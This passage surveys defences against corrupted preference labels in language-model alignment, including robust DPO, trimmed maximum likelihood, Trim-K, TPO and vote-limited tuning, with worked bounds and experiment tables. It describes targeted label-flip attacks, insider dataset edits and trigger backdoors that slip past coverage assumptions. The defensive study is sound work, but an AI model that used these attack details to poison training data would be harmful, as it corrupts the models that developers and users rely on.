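Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, estimate a shared answer and a separate one for each honest source. They found that several common methods, including giving each source an outlier score, can have an error of order η√(d/m), where d is the number of parameters. The best possible rate is η/√m, so with 100 parameters these methods' error can be ten times larger. Hostile sources can each look normal while together shifting the estimate in one direction, like the coordinated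 records in the earlier filtering example. Tian and colleagues' method filters out such shared shifts, but its guarantee requires a smooth loss that is strongly convex near the solution, which a linear probe can satisfy and a fine-tuned language model generally does not. The method also cannot distinguish a hostile source from one with an unusual but legitimate view, so a developer should have experts review unusual annotators' work before deleting it.

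If one AI model supplies 80% of the labels, most of the labels come from a single source. Dividing its output into 50 batches does not create 50 independent sources, because the same mistake can appear in all of them. Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. A developer who relies on one model for most labels is in the semi-verified setting, and needs trusted labels on the kinds of request where the model may be systematically wrong.

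*An insider who edits the finished dataset* can corrupt records from every annotator, which leaves no clean source. In the example, changing 4 of each annotator's 8 boundary labels takes 200 edits, or 1% of the data, and makes half the labels in the region wrong. The annotators would still resemble one another, so comparing them would not reveal the edits. Tian and colleagues mention recent work that allows corruption both of whole sources and within each source, but it covers only estimating means. A more practical defence is to store a cryptographic hash of each record when it arrives, where the insider cannot change it. Any later edit to the record would then produce a mismatch, although the hashes cannot show whether the annotator labelled the record honestly.

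## Preference learning with guarantees against corrupted comparisons

Some methods of training on preference data provably limit the damage that corrupted labels can do. Many of the proofs assume that labels flip at random, and a method built on that assumption can do worse than ordinary training when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. The proofs that allow for an attacker hold for simple models and require honest comparisons that cover the relevant kinds of answer well.

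### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the DPO loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Suppose each label flips independently with a probability η that the developer knows. Let L be the usual loss on a comparison as labelled, and L′ the loss with the label reversed. Robust DPO minimizes

((1 − η)L − ηL′) / (1 − 2η).

In the earlier example of a 2-point lead, L is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one. At η = 10%, the corrected loss is −0.12 for a correct label and 2.38 for a flipped one. Nine labels in ten are correct, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 2.38 = 0.13, which is the loss on clean data. The average corrected loss equals the clean loss for any lead and any flip rate below one half.

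When a log-linear policy with d weights is trained on n comparisons with a flip rate of η, its average true reward falls short of the best policy's by an amount of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2η). Reaching a given reward therefore takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data as it would without flips, or 1.6 times as much at η = 10% and 25 times at η = 40%. The proof also requires the reference policy's answers to vary in every feature direction.

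In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of 10,000 comparisons that rewarded positive film reviews. The average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model raised the reward of a policy trained with PPO from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 on clean labels.

### When an attacker picks the flips

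The correction undoes only flips that fall evenly. If a share w of the labels on one kind of comparison favours answer A, ordinary training fits a preference of w for A, while the corrected loss fits

(w − η) / (1 − 2η).

In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 honest labels favour a plain answer over a long-winded one. Random flips at η = 30% leave about 580 labels favouring the plain answer, and the formula restores the true 70%. An attacker who flips 300 of the 700 leaves 400. Ordinary training then fits a preference of 40%, and the corrected loss fits 25%, further from the true 70%. If the attacker pushes w below η on some topic, the corrected loss has no minimum there, and training keeps widening the wrong answer's lead.

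The developer also has to know η. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, but an attacker who corrupts the whole dataset also corrupts the part held back for validation.

### Robust estimation with a corrupted share η

Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to inspect the finished dataset and rewrite up to a share η of the comparisons, answers and labels alike. They call this Huber contamination, but in the terms used here it is closer to nasty noise. Their basic method has four steps:

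1. Split the data at random into three parts. Use the first to estimate how the features of paired answers differ, with a method that tolerates corrupted records.
2. Rescale the second part accordingly and filter out outliers.
3. Fit a linear reward model to the second part by trimmed maximum likelihood. This alternates between keeping the share 1 − η of comparisons that the current model fits best and refitting the model to them.
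4. Train a policy on the third part, using the fitted rewards and a reinforcement learning algorithm that also tolerates corruption.

The theorems bound the *suboptimality gap*, the difference in average true reward between a target policy and the trained one. The *coverage* of the honest data, meaning how well they represent different kinds of answer, affects how the bound depends on η. The last two columns of the table show only the factor that depends on η. Because the other factors differ between rows, readers can use these columns to compare how fast the bounds shrink as η falls, but not to tell which bound is smallest.

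| Coverage assumption | Dependence on η | At η = 1% | At η = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: comparisons vary in every feature direction | η · exp(√ln(1/η)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Low relative condition number | η^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √η | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The bound for uniform coverage is divided by ξ, the smallest amount of variation in any direction. In the earlier example with three answers, the harmful answer C appeared in 100 of 10,000 comparisons. If a single feature sets C apart, ξ is about 1%, so at η = 1% the division cancels the benefit of a small η. No method could avoid this, because the attacker can rewrite all 100 comparisons that involve C.

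The other two assumptions are easier to satisfy, because they concern only how well the data cover the answers the target policy would write. Mandal and colleagues use them with a pessimistic method, which builds a set of plausible reward models and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable one. C appears in so few comparisons that it would score very low under some plausible model, so a pessimistic policy would tend to avoid it.

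The guarantees are still weak at realistic sizes. With d = 100 features and one decision per answer, the true rewards of two policies can differ by at most 20. Ignoring constants, the bound in the last row of the table is d^(3/2)√η, which is below 20 only when η is under 0.04%.

### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

Flipping a label in log-linear DPO shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, which the attacks described earlier exploit. The researchers who designed those attacks have since used the same fact for defence. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose Trim-K Robust-DPO:

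1. Give each comparison the score s = β‖Δψ‖, where Δψ is the difference between the two answers' features. This is how far a flip would move the gradient. Reversing a label changes only the sign of Δψ, so flips cannot alter the scores.
2. Remove the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is at least the number of labels the attacker can flip.
3. Run ordinary DPO on the rest.

The method makes no attempt to identify the flipped labels. Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K highest scores and δ the highest score that remains. The average gradient then differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

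(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term bounds the *clean bias*, which comes from discarding honest data. The second bounds the effect of any flips that survive.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the others have a score of 0.5, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. The clean bias is at most (50 + 200)/10,000 = 0.025 and the surviving attack is at most 50/9,900 = 0.005, for a total of 0.030. Without trimming, the same attacker could shift the average gradient by at most 200/10,000 = 0.020. Trimming therefore makes the bound worse. This happens whenever δ is above zero, because the first term already contains S/N.

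Trimming can still help, because the real clean bias is often smaller than its bound. If the policy already predicts each honest label with 90% confidence, each comparison contributes only a tenth of its score to the gradient. The clean bias is then at most 0.0025 and the total about 0.008, well below 0.020. But a developer without clean labels cannot verify this.

Yang and colleagues convert the gradient bound Δ into a bound on the policy. If training stays within a limited region where the loss has curvature of at least μ, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the clean one is at most ½(Δ/μ)² for every prompt. But μ is very small when there are many features. With 384 features, as in their main experiments, and a score of 1 for every comparison, μ is at most 0.00065. Even with K at 1% of the data, the bound on the KL divergence is over 1,000, while the largest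 divergence in those experiments was about 1.1.

They also propose two variants. Soft-Trim-K keeps the K highest-scoring comparisons but gives them less weight. With the settings in their main experiment, the highest-scoring comparison gets 9% of its normal weight, and this rises to nearly 100% at the cut-off. The other variant adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which increases the curvature but biases the result even on clean data.

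### When trimming helps and when it hurts

Yang and colleagues tested these defences on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows each method's KL divergence from a policy trained by DPO on clean data (lower is better), averaged over prompts with 100 candidate answers each. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, gives less weight to high-loss comparisons. WDPO is a method for handling differences between training data and later use.

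| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-scoring comparisons flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
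| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO did best against random flips, but under targeted flips its divergence was almost four times that of ordinary DPO. This fits the calculation above, in which the correction magnifies the attacker's changes.

Trim-K did best in the third column, where the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that the method removes. The targeted attack chose flips to push the policy towards an opposite target, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them. Under this attack, trimming alone did worse than no defence. With the penalty, trimming lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118, so the penalty accounted for most of the improvement. WDPO did slightly better still, but its divergence was about 0.1 in every column, so it may learn less from all labels, corrupted or not.

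Most attackers could corrupt nowhere near 30% of the comparisons, so Yang and colleagues also ran the targeted attack at lower rates, on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. The resulting divergences are based on two candidate answers per prompt, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K | Penalty only | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
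| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At 5%, the penalty at least doubled the divergence, and trimming alone did not improve on ordinary DPO on any dataset. Trimming alone also did worse than no defence at 10%, 20% and 30%. On this evidence, a developer who expects an attacker to control 1% of the data has little reason to use either defence.

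A developer must also guess K. With 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing the results with a clean policy, which a real developer would not have. Without the penalty, K = 0 (no trimming) was the best choice in 16 of 18 runs.

### Limiting the lead that a label can justify

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use distributionally robust training, which minimizes the worst loss over a set of distributions close to the training data. One part of their method assumes that each label could be wrong with a probability of up to ρ. When the labelled answer is ahead, the worst-case loss is

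L + ρ × lead.

Robust DPO and TPO adjust the loss in opposite directions. The corrected loss in robust DPO can be written as L − η/(1 − 2η) × lead, which strengthens the push towards every label to make up for flipped labels that cancel honest ones. TPO stops rewarding increases in the lead beyond ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 points at ρ = 10%.

Jian and Yang compared the methods on a language model with 1 billion parameters, flipping between 10% and 40% of the labels. Robust DPO ranked test pairs most accurately when the flips were random. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest gap in reward, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at higher ones. Every method lost accuracy as the corruption rate rose. The comparison was somewhat unfair to robust DPO, because Jian and Yang set its assumed flip rate no higher than 20%. They also tuned all the methods on clean validation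 data.

The theorem for TPO shows that, with enough data, training approaches the best policy for the worst-case loss. It does not cover these attacks because it assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. The limit ρ also applies to each label separately, so an attacker who reverses a few labels outright exceeds it even if the overall corruption rate is tiny.

### Reducing each round of feedback to one vote

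A developer can also restrict how much information the final model takes from the data. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, start with a trained model and generate a random variation of it. In a simplified version of their method, s users vote on which of the two is better, and the developer keeps the winner. After b rounds, the votes have influenced the model only through b yes-or-no results. If an attacker controls m votes in each round, the theorem bounds the probability that the final model changes by

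b(2m + 1)/√(2πs).

With a billion users and 100 rounds, keeping this probability below 5% allows 19 corrupted votes per round. The printed formula also appears to be too small by a factor of two. If 100 users vote at random, changing one vote can alter the result about 16% of the time, but the formula gives 12%. Doubling it reduces the limit from 19 votes to 9.

The bound is this strict because it allows for nearly tied votes. If 51% of a billion users prefer one model, an attacker must change about 10 million votes to reverse the result. Close votes probably become more common as the improvements get smaller. In tests on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, a few hundred model evaluations improved results on mathematics problems. The method can therefore supplement ordinary training, but it does not remove a backdoor already in the starting model.

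### Neural networks, backdoors and safe policies

The proof for Trim-K does not extend to neural networks, where the gradient shift from a flip changes during training. A score computed before training may therefore become wrong. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a network with eight hidden units, with 30% of the labels flipped. Trimming alone raised the divergence from 0.213 to 0.297. The penalty alone lowered it to 0.141, and the two together to 0.115. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered it further, to 0.106.

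Backdoors break the coverage assumptions behind the theorems of Chowdhury, Mandal and their colleagues. If no honest comparison contains the trigger, the honest data do not vary along the trigger's direction in feature space. The curvature in that direction is then close to zero, which makes the bound in the Trim-K theorem very large. That theorem also covers only label flips. An attacker who writes the answers can choose pairs with similar features, which survive the trimming because their scores are low.

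As the three-answer example showed, training can turn a small error in the reward model into a harmful policy, a problem known as reward overoptimization. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) address this problem together with corrupted preferences and a bias towards long answers in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*. They note that most earlier work treats only one of the three.

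Mandal and colleagues do bound the final policy's performance, but only its average reward. When dangerous prompts are rare, that average can be misleading in the same way as a classifier's overall error rate. In the example with 100 features, a harmful answer can lower the reward by at most 20 points. Even at that maximum, if one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a policy that always complies loses only 0.002 points on average.
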